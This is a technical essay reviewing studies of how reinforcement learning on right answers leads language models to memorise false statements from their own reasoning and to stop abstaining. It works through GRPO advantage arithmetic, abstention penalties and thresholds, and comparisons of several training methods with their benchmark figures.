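Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, illustrate this with a question whose answer is Mount Everest. In its reasoning, the model writes that Everest is in Arizona and is 3,000 metres tall, then retracts both claims and answers correctly. Trying ideas and dropping the bad ones helps with some problems. A model that miscounts the letter r in "raspberry", for example, can reread the word and correct itself. But when the question is about a mountain,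 the model has nothing to reread, so each new idea may be another false statement.

The same thing happens with questions about pictures. *ContextRL* (2026) describes a model that chose the correct option in a physics question about magnets after mistaking a repelling pair for an attracting one. A reward based on the final answer would have reinforced the mistake.

### How much credit a false statement gets

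When right answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, the GRPO formula gives each right rollout an advantage of √((1 − p)/p), where p is the share of the group that is right. For a group of eight:

| Right rollouts | Advantage of each right rollout | Advantage of each wrong rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

When only one of eight rollouts is right, a false statement in that rollout gets seven times as much credit as it would if seven of the eight were right. If falsehoods spread this way, hard questions should do the most harm, because few of their rollouts are right.

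The advantages in a group add up to zero, so a false statement that was equally common in right and wrong rollouts would gain no probability on average. But there are so many false things to say about a mountain that a particular one may appear in only one rollout. Its probability then rises or falls depending on whether that rollout's final answer was right, even though the statement may not have influenced the answer.

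### Following false statements through training

Atmakuru and Goyal tested whether models learn these statements, using six open models from the Qwen and Olmo families with 4 to 30 billion parameters. They trained the models on two sets of 3,609 questions. The first set, from QuALITY, covers 265 articles and short books. They continued pretraining the models on these texts, then trained them to answer the questions from memory. The second set came from TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions. For this set, they started from models that their developers had already post-trained. In both cases they ran GRPO for one pass through the questions, with eight rollouts per question and no KL penalty.

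They then followed individual false statements:

1. For each question that had both right and wrong rollouts, they picked a right one at random. GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, looked for a false statement in its reasoning, checking against the original text for QuALITY and the web for TriviaQA.
2. GPT-4.1-mini turned the false statement into a multiple-choice question, with the falsehood as one option and three plausible alternatives.
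3. The model in training answered that question at nine checkpoints, one before reinforcement learning and eight spaced evenly through it.

The memorisation score compares the model's choices before and after it wrote the falsehood:

memorisation score = (share of later checkpoints that choose the falsehood) − (1 if the last checkpoint before it chose the falsehood, otherwise 0)

Suppose a model writes a falsehood between the fourth and fifth training checkpoints. If it doesn't choose that falsehood at the fourth checkpoint but does at three of the four later ones, the score is 0.75, or 75 points.

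Models may grow more confident in all sorts of statements during training, so the experiment needed a control. Atmakuru and Goyal collected false statements in the same way from 1,000 held-out questions that the models never trained on. They also collected falsehoods from training rollouts whose final answer was wrong. These are the average scores over the six models, with the last column calculated from the separate figures for each model:

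| Questions | Falsehoods from right rollouts | Falsehoods from held-out questions | Falsehoods from wrong rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | +5.66 | +0.47 | −0.17 |
| TriviaQA | +4.01 | −0.13 | −1.98 |
| Both | +4.83 | +0.17 | −1.08 |

Falsehoods from right rollouts had a positive score in all twelve combinations of model and question set, ranging from 3.19 to 6.88. Falsehoods from wrong rollouts are the most informative comparison, because the model also wrote them in training, about the same kinds of question. The main difference was the sign of the advantage, so credit from the final answer very probably caused the positive scores. The gain from reinforced falsehoods was also several times larger than the loss from discouraged ones, so the loss didn't cancel the gain.

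An increase of 4.83 points means the model chooses about one more falsehood in every 21 choices. The effect on each statement is modest, but there were many statements. When GPT-4.1-mini labelled the reasoning in 200 rollouts with correct final answers from each model, it found a false statement in 27% to 55% of the sentences. Meanwhile, accuracy on held-out questions, the usual measure, rose over two passes through the data by an average of 8.9 points for QuALITY and 3.2 for TriviaQA.

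### Retractions, hard questions and lost caution

Retracting a false statement did not keep the model from learning it. On TriviaQA, retracted falsehoods scored within 0.18 points of unretracted ones in every model, with an average difference of 0.08. Atmakuru and Goyal also compared retracted and unretracted falsehoods from the same rollouts and found no statistically significant difference in any of the six models.

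The way a model generates text helps to explain this. The probability that it writes a falsehood and then retracts it is the probability of the falsehood given the question, multiplied by the probability of the retraction given the falsehood. A positive advantage raises both probabilities. The multiple-choice question tests only the first, because it presents the falsehood without the reasoning that led to a retraction. In ordinary use, the model might still retract the falsehood, since training has also reinforced retraction.

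Hard questions had the largest effect, as the advantage formula predicts. Memorisation scores generally rose in all six models as the number of correct rollouts fell. A model learns little from the hardest factual questions, because recalling one fact teaches it no method that works on others, and these questions also carry the greatest risk.

Atmakuru and Goyal then replaced one of the alternatives in each question with "None of the above". After the models had written a falsehood and earned credit for it, they chose this option about 22% of the time, down from about 30% (a fall of 7.23 percentage points). For falsehoods from held-out questions, the average hardly changed, although individual models moved by up to 5 points. For falsehoods from wrong rollouts, all the models became more likely to choose "None of the above", by between 4 and 21 points. Choosing it isn't quite the same as abstaining,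 because a model must doubt all the other options to assert that they are wrong. Still, the drop shows that the models became less willing to reject falsehoods that had earned them credit.

After a second pass through the data, the models generally still recalled the falsehoods about as well as they had just after learning them. Replacing GRPO with PPO gave similar scores, which is unsurprising because the reward was the same.

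Adding a KL penalty lowered the average score on QuALITY only from 5.66 to 5.14, and the score rose slightly in one model. But the penalty's weight was 0.001, a fortieth of the weight in *DeepSeekMath*. A stronger penalty might prevent more memorisation, though it would probably also slow the learning of right answers. The study didn't test any other remedy.

### What the multiple-choice test can't tell

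A model that picks a falsehood from a list may never write it in answer to an open question. Atmakuru and Goyal acknowledge this and don't claim that free-form errors rise by the same amount. To get closer to free-form answering, they measured the probability that each model gave to writing the falsehood after the original question. This probability rose sharply at the update that reinforced the falsehood and stayed higher, with no comparable rise for held-out falsehoods. The models would therefore probably write some of these falsehoods more often too, but finding out how much more often would require testing their free-form answers.

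A model might also choose a falsehood because all the alternatives are wrong too. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the options and often left out the true answer, which appeared in the options for only 39 of 200 sampled TriviaQA questions. On those 39, the model being trained chose the truth 27 times before one pass of training and 15 times after it, while its choices of the falsehood rose from 8 to 14. These numbers are small, but they are the most worrying in the study because they suggest that training replaced correct answers with invented ones.

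Relying on GPT-4.1-mini to identify falsehoods seems less of a problem. One of the two researchers checked 200 of the TriviaQA statements it had marked as false and found that 98% were false. The labels for retractions were less accurate, at 87% for retracted statements and 91% for the rest, which could hide a small difference between the two groups. Shuffling the options or writing new alternatives changed the scores by less than a quarter of a point.

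### Rewards that teach a model to stop abstaining

Rewarding only right answers can also change how a model responds to unanswerable questions. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models with PPO on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, then tested them on unsolvable problems, for instance ones missing a necessary number. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer.

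All four models abstained less after training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 30% of one set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% after. The researchers call this drop the hallucination tax. However, the models' average rate of abstaining on unanswerable problems was already low before training, somewhere between 0 and about 20%.

The reward explains the direction of the change. A right answer earned 1, while a wrong answer and an abstention both earned 0. If the model abstains in one rollout and solves the problem in another, the abstention scores below the baseline and training discourages it. If no rollout is right, abstaining scores the same as a wrong answer. Because the reward never reinforces abstention, a model trained only on solvable problems gradually stops abstaining.

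Shi and colleagues therefore replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which "I don't know" earned a reward of 1 and any other answer earned 0. They used o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, to make real problems unanswerable, for example by removing a key condition or making it vague. The table compares ordinary training with the 10% mixture. SelfAware is a set of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, and GSM8K contains solvable school mathematics problems.

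| Model | Abstains on altered problems | Abstains on SelfAware | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 73% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% → 90% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 75% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 1% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% |

Three of the models became far more cautious than they were before training. The fourth, a small model specialised in mathematics, barely changed on the mathematics problems until unanswerable ones made up 30% of the mixture. Larger shares of unanswerable problems reduced accuracy more in some models. When half the problems were unanswerable, Llama's average accuracy on solvable problems fell from about 36% to 25%.

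Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to recognise the limits of their own knowledge. The results on SelfAware are weak evidence for that, because nobody can answer its questions. Learning to detect missing conditions may not help a model with a question such as "When is Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday?", which has an answer and no missing conditions. The solvable test questions were also all mathematical, so a model that had started to answer "I don't know" to every factual question would have scored 100% on SelfAware and lost no points elsewhere. Some labels in the mixture were also wrong. About 13% of the altered problems failed a manual check, some because they still had an answer.

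Both studies found that rewarding right answers made models less cautious. Adding unanswerable problems changes when a model abstains, but it doesn't stop a false statement about Arizona from earning credit when the final answer, Everest, is correct.

### Scoring the reasoning as well as the answer

One way to withhold that credit is to check the reasoning. Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, had GPT-4o-mini split each rollout's reasoning into separate facts and compare them with a knowledge base. The total reward added three parts:

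- +1 if the response had the right format, and −1 if not
- +2 for a right answer, +1 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer
- the share of facts in the reasoning that the knowledge base supported, between 0 and 1

With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, wrong answers fell from 78.0% to 57.7% on 300 questions from SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, while abstentions rose from 20.3% to 40.7%. The remaining answers, which were right, stayed at about 1.7%, or five questions out of 300. The model had learned to abstain on questions it would have got wrong, which is useful, but it had not learned more facts.

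The fact-checking probably contributed little to this result. Ren and colleagues also trained the same model with TruthRL, a method that scores an abstention between a right and a wrong answer but doesn't check the reasoning. That gave 61.0% wrong answers. With a second model, TruthRL gave fewer wrong answers than KnowRL on SimpleQA (56.0% against 60.3%), though KnowRL did better with both models on a Chinese version of the test.

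KnowRL also leaves the original credit problem unsolved, because it gives the whole rollout a single reward. In a group of three well-formatted rollouts, one with a right answer and half-false reasoning earns 3.5, one that abstains after entirely true reasoning earns 3, and one with a wrong answer after entirely true reasoning earns 1. The first has the highest advantage, about +0.93, which applies to every false statement in it.

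### Giving each sentence its own credit

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, introduced FSPO, which adjusts the advantage sentence by sentence. A separate checking model compares each sentence of the reasoning with a supplied passage, such as part of a Wikipedia article. If the passage contradicts a sentence in a rollout with a positive advantage, FSPO flips that sentence's advantage to negative. If the passage supports a sentence in a rollout with a negative advantage, FSPO flips that sentence's advantage to positive. Sentences that the passage neither supports nor contradicts, such as "Wait, let me think", keep the rollout's advantage.

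In the Everest example, if the rollout had an advantage of +2.65, the right answer would keep +2.65 but the sentence about Arizona would get −2.65. That reverses the credit that Atmakuru and Goyal blame for memorisation.

After FSPO training, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy at telling correct answers from fabricated ones on the HaluEval test was 83.0%, up from 48.0% for the base model before any reinforcement learning. Some of that gain may have come from ordinary training on the same questions. Li and Ng also compared FSPO with plain GRPO, and their graphs show that FSPO led to higher accuracy on HaluEval and mathematics, and to more factual reasoning.

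Another group later found much smaller gains. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, trained three models with GRPO, FSPO and their own method, SSC-GRPO, on the same data. The scores below are averages over the three models. TruthfulQA's questions invite common misconceptions, and HotpotQA's require combining several facts.

| Test | GRPO | FSPO | SSC-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
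| HaluEval | 63.6% | 65.5% | 65.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 38.1% | 36.3% | 39.8% |
| HotpotQA | 17.1% | 18.3% | 18.1% |

FSPO was 2 points better than GRPO on HaluEval and about 2 points worse on TruthfulQA. Researchers promoting a new method may tune the older one less carefully, but differences of this size would make sentence-level credit a minor improvement. These tests also mostly score final answers, so they could miss a reduction in the false statements that models learn from their own reasoning. Atmakuru and Goyal's memorisation score would be a better test of these methods.

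SSC-GRPO needs no supplied passage. It compares each step of a rollout with other rollouts for the same question, and the model being trained judges whether they support or contradict that step. Hu and colleagues chose this approach because many reasoning errors concern facts the model can recall in other contexts. They turned a small Qwen model's errors on a set of reasoning problems into separate questions, and found that nearly 70% of its failures involved a fact it could state correctly when asked about it directly.

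The method changes the credit only slightly, however. It multiplies a step's advantage by a weight, which for a right rollout is

weight = 1 + 0.05 × z

where z is the number of standard deviations by which the step's agreement with other rollouts is above or below the rollout's average. The weight always stays between 0.8 and 1.2. If the Arizona sentence is one standard deviation below average, its advantage falls from +2.65 to about +2.52, so training still reinforces it. Hu and colleagues found that larger adjustments made training less stable. Agreement is also a poor guide when every rollout contains the same falsehood, as with majority voting. Despite these limits, each training step took about 45% longer than with plain GRPO.

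### When checking is practical

Some subjects allow checks that are more reliable and take less compute. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) first trains a model to write its reasoning in a fixed structure, so that a program can extract each claim and check it against rules or a solver without using a language model as a judge. *VeriLogic* (2026) applies a similar idea to logic problems, where a program can often check each inference. Neither approach extends easily to birthdays, because no rule can determine a person's date of birth.

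The rollouts in Atmakuru and Goyal's sample from TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, had about 12 sentences each, so checking every sentence in all eight rollouts for each of 3,609 questions would take roughly 350,000 checks in a single pass. The designers of a checker also have to decide how it should treat retractions. If it penalises every false sentence, the model may stop proposing and rejecting ideas, which would make it worse at mathematics. If it exempts retracted sentences, the model may go on learning them.

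A compromise would be to give retracted falsehoods an advantage of zero, so that training neither rewards nor punishes them. Supervised fine-tuning has an equivalent called loss masking, which leaves chosen tokens out of the loss. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) uses it to train a model on examples with a first answer, a separate check and a revised answer.

A developer without the resources to check sentences could still drop factual questions that the model gets right in only one or two rollouts out of eight, since those gave the highest memorisation scores. This requires only the rewards that GRPO already computes. The model would lose some practice at recalling facts it barely knows. Mathematics problems of the same difficulty should stay in, because their rare correct solutions are worth learning.

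## Setting the penalty for a wrong answer

Rewarding a model only for right answers gradually trains it to stop abstaining, as Shi and colleagues found with mathematics problems. The obvious remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers, and the size of the deduction determines how sure the model should be before it answers.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know". If the model believes its best answer has probability q of being right, the expected score for giving that answer is q, while abstaining always scores 0. Answering is therefore better whenever q is above zero. If the model is certain that every answer it could give is wrong, answering and abstaining have the same expected score.

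A guess at a stranger's birthday may have a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Over 365 such questions, guessing gives about one right date and 364 false ones. If a right answer scores 1 and wrong answers and abstentions both score 0, guessing scores about 1 point more in total than abstaining on all of them. Raising the score for a right answer widens this gap, and scoring wrong answers at −1 doesn't remove it if abstentions also score −1.

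Kalai and colleagues compare this with students who guess on multiple-choice exams and bluff on written ones. They note that bluffs are often specific, such as "September 30" rather than "Sometime in autumn". The vague reply would be true of Adam Kalai's birthday, but a grader that requires a day and a month would give it no credit.

### Three outcomes and a threshold

The alternative is to give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −λ for a wrong answer. Answering then earns, on average,

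q − λ(1 − q)

This is above zero when q is greater than

t = λ/(1 + λ)

so the model should answer when q exceeds t and abstain when it falls short. The rule is much older than language models. C. K. Chow published it in 1970 for pattern recognition, where a machine may reject an input instead of classifying it.

A threshold t requires a penalty of λ = t/(1 − t), so penalties of 1, 3 and 9 give thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but its own formula gives 3. With a penalty of 2, a model that is 70% sure gains 0.1 points on average by answering, although it should abstain under the stated threshold.

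United Nations University's *Why AI Keeps Making Up Facts* compares such penalties to those on older versions of the SAT, the American university entrance exam. These versions deducted a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a five-option question, which gives a threshold of 0.2. A blind guess is right 20% of the time, so it earned nothing on average, but a student who could rule out one option still gained by guessing among the rest.

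Suppose a model faces 100 questions, and q is 0.95 on 40 of them and 0.2 on the other 60. On average, it gets 50 right and 50 wrong if it answers everything, and 38 right and 2 wrong if it abstains on the 60 hard questions.

| Penalty λ | Threshold t | Score for answering all 100 | Score for answering only the 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 38 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 36 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −100 | 32 |
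| 9 | 0.9 | −400 | 20 |

For any λ between 0.25 and 19, the best policy is the same: answer the easy questions and abstain on the hard ones. Above 19, even the easy questions fall below the threshold, so the model should abstain on every question. But real questions are spread over the whole range of q, so each change in λ moves some of them across the threshold.

The calculation also assumes that the model can tell the two groups apart. If it can't, it has to treat every question as having q = 0.5. Any penalty above 1 then makes not answering the best policy, and the model loses the 38 right answers along with the wrong ones.

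### Training with a penalty of 1

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, used λ = 1, so that a wrong answer costs as much as a right one earns. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other question sets (NaturalQuestions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue). For comparison, they trained the same models with a two-valued reward that gave +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. These are averages over the four sets when the models had to answer from memory:

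| Training | Llama: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% / 53.1% / 14.8% | 22.7% / 61.4% / 15.9% |
| Two-valued reward | 36.7% / 63.3% / 0% | 28.6% / 70.6% / 0.8% |
| Penalty of 1 | 31.0% / 20.5% / 48.5% | 18.6% / 12.9% / 68.5% |

With the penalty, Llama's rate of right answers fell by about 1 percentage point and its rate of wrong answers fell by 33. Qwen's rate of right answers fell by about 4 points. When Llama could consult retrieved documents, its right answers rose from 37.7% before training to 44.4% after, and its wrong answers fell from 54.1% to 18.8%.

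The Llama model trained with the penalty also tended to abstain on questions it was unlikely to get right. On a subset of CRAG questions that almost no method answered correctly, it abstained 84.5% of the time, while the version trained with the two-valued reward got nearly all of them wrong.

Wei and colleagues then changed the score for abstaining to −0.5 or +0.5, leaving the other two scores at +1 and −1. This also changes λ. With +0.5 for abstaining, subtracting 0.5 from all three scores and doubling the results gives 1, 0 and −3. Neither step affects which choice is best, so the effective penalty is 3. By the same reasoning, −0.5 for abstaining gives an effective penalty of 1/3.

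They concluded that a score of 0 works best. However, they judged the models by right answers minus wrong answers, which is itself a penalty of 1 and so favours the model trained for it. Scoring their CRAG results with other penalties gives a different picture:

| Abstention score in training (effective λ) | Right / wrong / abstained | Score at λ = 1/3 | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
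| −0.5 (1/3) | 57.7% / 26.9% / 15.4% | 48.7 | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 (1) | 56.6% / 19.4% / 24.0% | 50.1 | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| +0.5 (3) | 50.5% / 15.8% / 33.7% | 45.2 | 34.7 | 3.1 |

If a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good, only the model trained for that penalty does better than a model that never answers.

### Penalties from 0 to 20

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, call the three-outcome reward Reinforced Hesitation and trained a separate model for each of several penalties. One set of runs used Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, and the two hardest levels of MATH, a collection of competition problems. They tested each model on 2,538 problems with 16 rollouts per problem:

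| Penalty λ | Threshold t | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Share of answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 85.8% | 6.1% | 8.2% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 0.83 | 81.8% | 5.2% | 13.0% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 95.8% |

Raising the penalty from 0 to 1 reduced wrong answers by 5.2 points and right answers by only 0.9 points. Raising it from 5 to 10 reduced wrong answers by another 2.5 points but right answers by 19 points, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than about 7.6 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

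In between, the choice hardly mattered. Judging by these figures, the model trained with λ = 1 would score highest at penalties of 1, 2 and 5, though its lead at 5 is under a point. The results may slightly overstate performance, because Mohamadi and colleagues picked each run's best checkpoint using the same problems on which they report its results.

Their other runs used a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, and logic puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. Without a penalty, about 15% of answers were wrong and the model almost never abstained. With moderate penalties, errors fell to a few per cent, and the model abstained on most of the hard puzzles but only 5–10% of the easy ones, a sharper separation than in the earlier runs.

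In the run with λ = 10, the model abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles around step 80 of training, but by step 300 that rate had fallen back to 10%. A developer who stopped the run at step 80 would have concluded that the penalty was far too high.

With λ = 20, the model ended up abstaining on everything, both because the penalty was severe, with a demanding threshold of 0.95, and because training failed to find a much better policy that existed. The λ = 10 model was right on more than 99% of the puzzles it answered, and when Mohamadi and colleagues scored it with a penalty of 20, it earned 0.56 points per puzzle, compared with 0 for always abstaining.

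### Bluffing and blanket refusal

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) has the clearest example of a badly chosen penalty. The researchers gave +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and varied the score for abstaining, r. This sets the confidence threshold for answering at (1 + r)/2. They trained two small models, IBM's Granite-3.3-2B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen-3-4B-Instruct, on MedMCQA, a set of four-option questions from Indian medical entrance exams, with "I don't know" added as a fifth option.

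| Abstention score r | Effective λ | Threshold t | Granite: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 44.8% / 48.6% / 6.6% | 65.4% / 27.3% / 7.3% |
| −0.5 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 49.1% / 50.8% / 0% | 60.6% / 39.3% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 0.60 | 0.375 | 46.4% / 46.4% / 7.0% | 60.0% / 33.3% / 6.5% |
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 15.0% / 6.0% / 78.0% | 55.7% / 27.0% / 16.0% |
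| +0.3 | 1.86 | 0.65 | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48.0% / 10.3% / 41.0% |

At r = −0.5, neither model ever abstained. Abstaining had no advantage, because a blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, which meets the threshold for answering. At r = +0.3, Granite became useless because it refused every question, while Qwen, which had more medical knowledge, remained usable and still answered more than half.

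Jha and colleagues conclude that scores from about −0.25 to 0.3 reduce errors on multiple-choice questions without a severe loss of accuracy. That doesn't fit Granite, which lost two thirds of its right answers at r = 0. Even Qwen, when trained at r = 0, was wrong as often as it was before training and right less often. The test set had only around 100 questions, so any of these percentages could easily be off by 10 points, but the gap between the two extremes is too large to be explained by that error.

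A high abstention rate doesn't prove that the penalty is too high. After training at r = 0, Granite abstained on 78% of questions, but its score under the training scheme rose from −4 to 9 points per 100 questions. Before training, it got fewer than half of the questions right, which is below the threshold for answering.

A better check is to make the model answer the questions on which it abstained. If the share of those answers that are right is above t, the model is too cautious for the chosen penalty. In the example with 100 questions, only 20% of the forced answers would be right, so the abstentions were justified at every penalty in the table except zero. To detect bluffing, the developer can group the answered questions by topic or difficulty and look for groups where the share of right answers is below t.

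Mohamadi and colleagues ran something close to the first check. Whenever the λ = 1 model abstained on a logic puzzle, they asked it again, up to 64 times. Abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5%, and correct answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%. Roughly 80% of the extra answers were correct, well above the 50% threshold, so the model had been abstaining on many puzzles it could solve.

Changing the penalty won't always stop a model from bluffing. When Jha and colleagues trained Granite on MATH with r = −0.25, it never abstained and got 34% of the problems wrong. Before training it had abstained on only 0.03% of them, so the rollouts contained almost no abstentions to reinforce. Fine-tuning it first on demonstrations that included "I don't know" made it abstain, but often far too much.

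### Adapting the reward to what the model knows

A fixed penalty is the same for every question. Wei and colleagues tried giving a reward of +1 for abstaining on questions that the model had failed in all 256 attempts before training. The model's average score fell slightly, from 25.6 to 23.2, and they suspect this was because the labels marking these questions went out of date as the model learned.

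*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) avoids stale labels by estimating the model's knowledge from the rollouts that GRPO already samples. If at least one rollout for a question is right, right answers earn +1, while wrong answers and abstentions earn −1. If none is right, abstentions earn +1 and wrong answers earn −1.

KARL changes the reward because many groups of rollouts contain only wrong answers and abstentions, and in such groups the fixed reward always reinforces abstaining. Early in training, this can push a model into abstaining on every question before it has learned to recall what it knows, as happened in one run with λ = 1. KARL therefore begins with a stage in which half of the questions use a plain reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for anything else. The second stage uses the adaptive reward for all questions. When the first stage used the plain reward for every question,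 the model stopped abstaining altogether, and the second stage couldn't restore abstention because no rollouts abstained.

Gao and colleagues trained on 19,200 questions from NaturalQuestions, which people had typed into Google, and tested on separate questions from the same source:

| Reward | Llama-3.1-8B: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen2.5-7B: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 38.7% / 55.3% / 6.0% | 23.0% / 44.5% / 32.5% |
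| Right answers only | 56.3% / 43.7% / 0% | 37.0% / 63.0% / 0% |
| Fixed, λ = 1 | 34.9% / 11.5% / 53.6% | 11.9% / 5.1% / 83.0% |
| KARL | 42.7% / 16.7% / 40.6% | 26.3% / 24.2% / 49.5% |

KARL gives more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the untrained models. Compared with the fixed penalty, it gives more of both, so which is better depends on how much harm an error does. For Llama, KARL is better if a wrong answer does less than about 1.5 times as much harm as a right answer does good. For Qwen, the threshold is about 0.75 times. On trivia and biomedical questions that the models hadn't trained on, the threshold was higher, between 1.2 and 3.4.

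KARL's test of knowledge is also lenient. For one of the 60 hard questions in the example, with q = 0.2, a group of eight answers will contain at least one right answer 83% of the time. KARL would therefore usually class the question as known and punish abstaining, although four answers in five are wrong. This may be why it produces more errors than the fixed penalty. Its reward also has no λ, so a developer who needs a threshold of 0.9 cannot set it directly. Requiring several right rollouts before punishing abstention would be a simple step towards a higher threshold.

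### Who should set the penalty

The penalty λ is the number of right answers needed to make up for one wrong one. Setting it means judging the consequences of a wrong answer, which is hard for the developer of a general model because the same question can come from people with very different needs. A question about the maximum dose of a drug could come from someone writing a quiz or from a nurse on a ward. Mohamadi and colleagues suggest a λ of 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis. They also say λ should reflect the work of checking an answer, which is negligible for trivia but can take hours for a mathematical proof. Their own training broke down at 20, so 100 is well above any penalty they showed to work.

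A fixed penalty also works badly when wrong answers harm some users more than others. Suppose half of users lose 1 point from a wrong answer and half lose 9. The average penalty is 5, which gives a threshold of 0.83. On a question with q = 0.7, a model trained with the average penalty abstains, and the first group misses an answer worth 0.4 points to them on average. On a question with q = 0.85, the model answers, and the second group loses 0.5 points on average. Each group would do better with a model trained with its own penalty.

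The company that builds a product on a model usually knows more than the model's developer about who will use it and how much an error would harm them. That company therefore seems the natural party to choose λ, within limits that the developer sets. The choice still needs testing against real questions. Mohamadi and colleagues treat the choice as empirical, to be made by looking at errors, abstentions and accuracy on a development set.

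### Stating the threshold in the prompt

If the right threshold depends on the user, the prompt could state it, so that one model serves everyone. Kalai and colleagues propose this for tests of language models, and it also applies to training. The instructions might tell the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident, because a wrong answer loses 3 points, a right one earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. They call a model behaviourally calibrated if it answers or abstains correctly at every stated threshold. The model doesn't have to report a probability, which is a separate skill with its own scoring methods.

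Telling a model the penalty has so far done little by itself. Mohamadi and colleagues gave 11 models released in 2024 and 2025 the scoring rule, with penalties of 1, 5, 25 and 100, and asked them to maximise their expected score. No model abstained on any of 1,273 medical questions at any penalty, and the models very rarely abstained on school mathematics. The penalty had more effect on graduate-level science questions, where GPT-4o abstained on 4.9% with no stated penalty and on 20.8% with a penalty of 100. In one mathematics problem with a penalty of 5, DeepSeek-V3 reasoned that the question was ambiguous and that "I don't know" was the safest reply, but then gave the wrong answer, 99076.92.

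Training on stated penalties helped only a little. Mohamadi and colleagues trained one model on MATH, drawing a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10 at random for each problem and stating it in the prompt. The model abstained more as the penalty rose, but its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across the separately trained models. A model trained with a constant penalty of 3.6, the average of the five values, did slightly better. Mohamadi and colleagues suggest that the changing penalty acted partly as noise in the reward.

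For now, separate models are the more dependable option, and they can be chained. A question goes first to the model trained with λ = 10. Each time a model abstains, the question passes to the next, trained with λ = 5, then 2, then 1. On MATH, this chain got 88.5% right and 6.9% wrong, with an average of 1.5 queries per problem. Adding the model trained without a penalty to the end of the chain raised these figures to 90.0% right and 10.0% wrong. The chain requires training and running several models instead of one. A company with cautious users could stop after the first model and accept 62.9% right and 2.8% wrong.

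## Making the penalty survive optimisation

A rational model would answer whenever its probability of being correct, q, was above the threshold t. Reinforcement learning instead adjusts parameters that all questions share, to make higher-scoring rollouts more likely. A penalty that would lead a rational agent to the right policy can therefore have almost no effect on a network, or can make it abstain on every question, and researchers have observed both outcomes.

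### How GRPO hides the size of the penalty

When a group contains only two kinds of outcome, GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the size of the penalty. Take eight rollouts for one question, of which 2 are right and 6 are wrong:

| Penalty λ | Mean reward | Right / wrong after subtracting the mean | Standard deviation | Right / wrong after dividing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | +1.5 / −0.5 | 0.87 | +1.73 / −0.58 |
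| 9 | −6.5 | +7.5 / −2.5 | 4.33 | +1.73 / −0.58 |

Raising λ from 1 to 9 makes the gap between a right and a wrong answer five times as wide, but it also makes the standard deviation five times as large, so the update stays the same. In a group with 6 wrong answers and 2 abstentions, each abstention likewise gets an advantage of +1.73 at any λ.

The size of the penalty does affect the advantages when a group contains all three outcomes. With 2 right answers, 4 wrong ones and 2 abstentions, the advantage of abstaining is +0.30 at λ = 1 and +0.89 at λ = 9. This probably explains why Wei and colleagues' models abstained more as the effective penalty rose, even though the training used the standard GRPO formula.

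The cancellation does the most harm once a model has begun to abstain often. Suppose a group of eight contains seven abstentions and one answer. A right answer then gets an advantage of +2.65 and a wrong one −2.65, whatever the penalty. On a question with q = 0.7, the average is

0.7 × 2.65 − 0.3 × 2.65 = +1.06

so training makes the model answer more often. At λ = 9 the threshold is 0.9, and the model should be abstaining on this question. Without the division, the average at λ = 9 would be −1.75, which pushes in the right direction.

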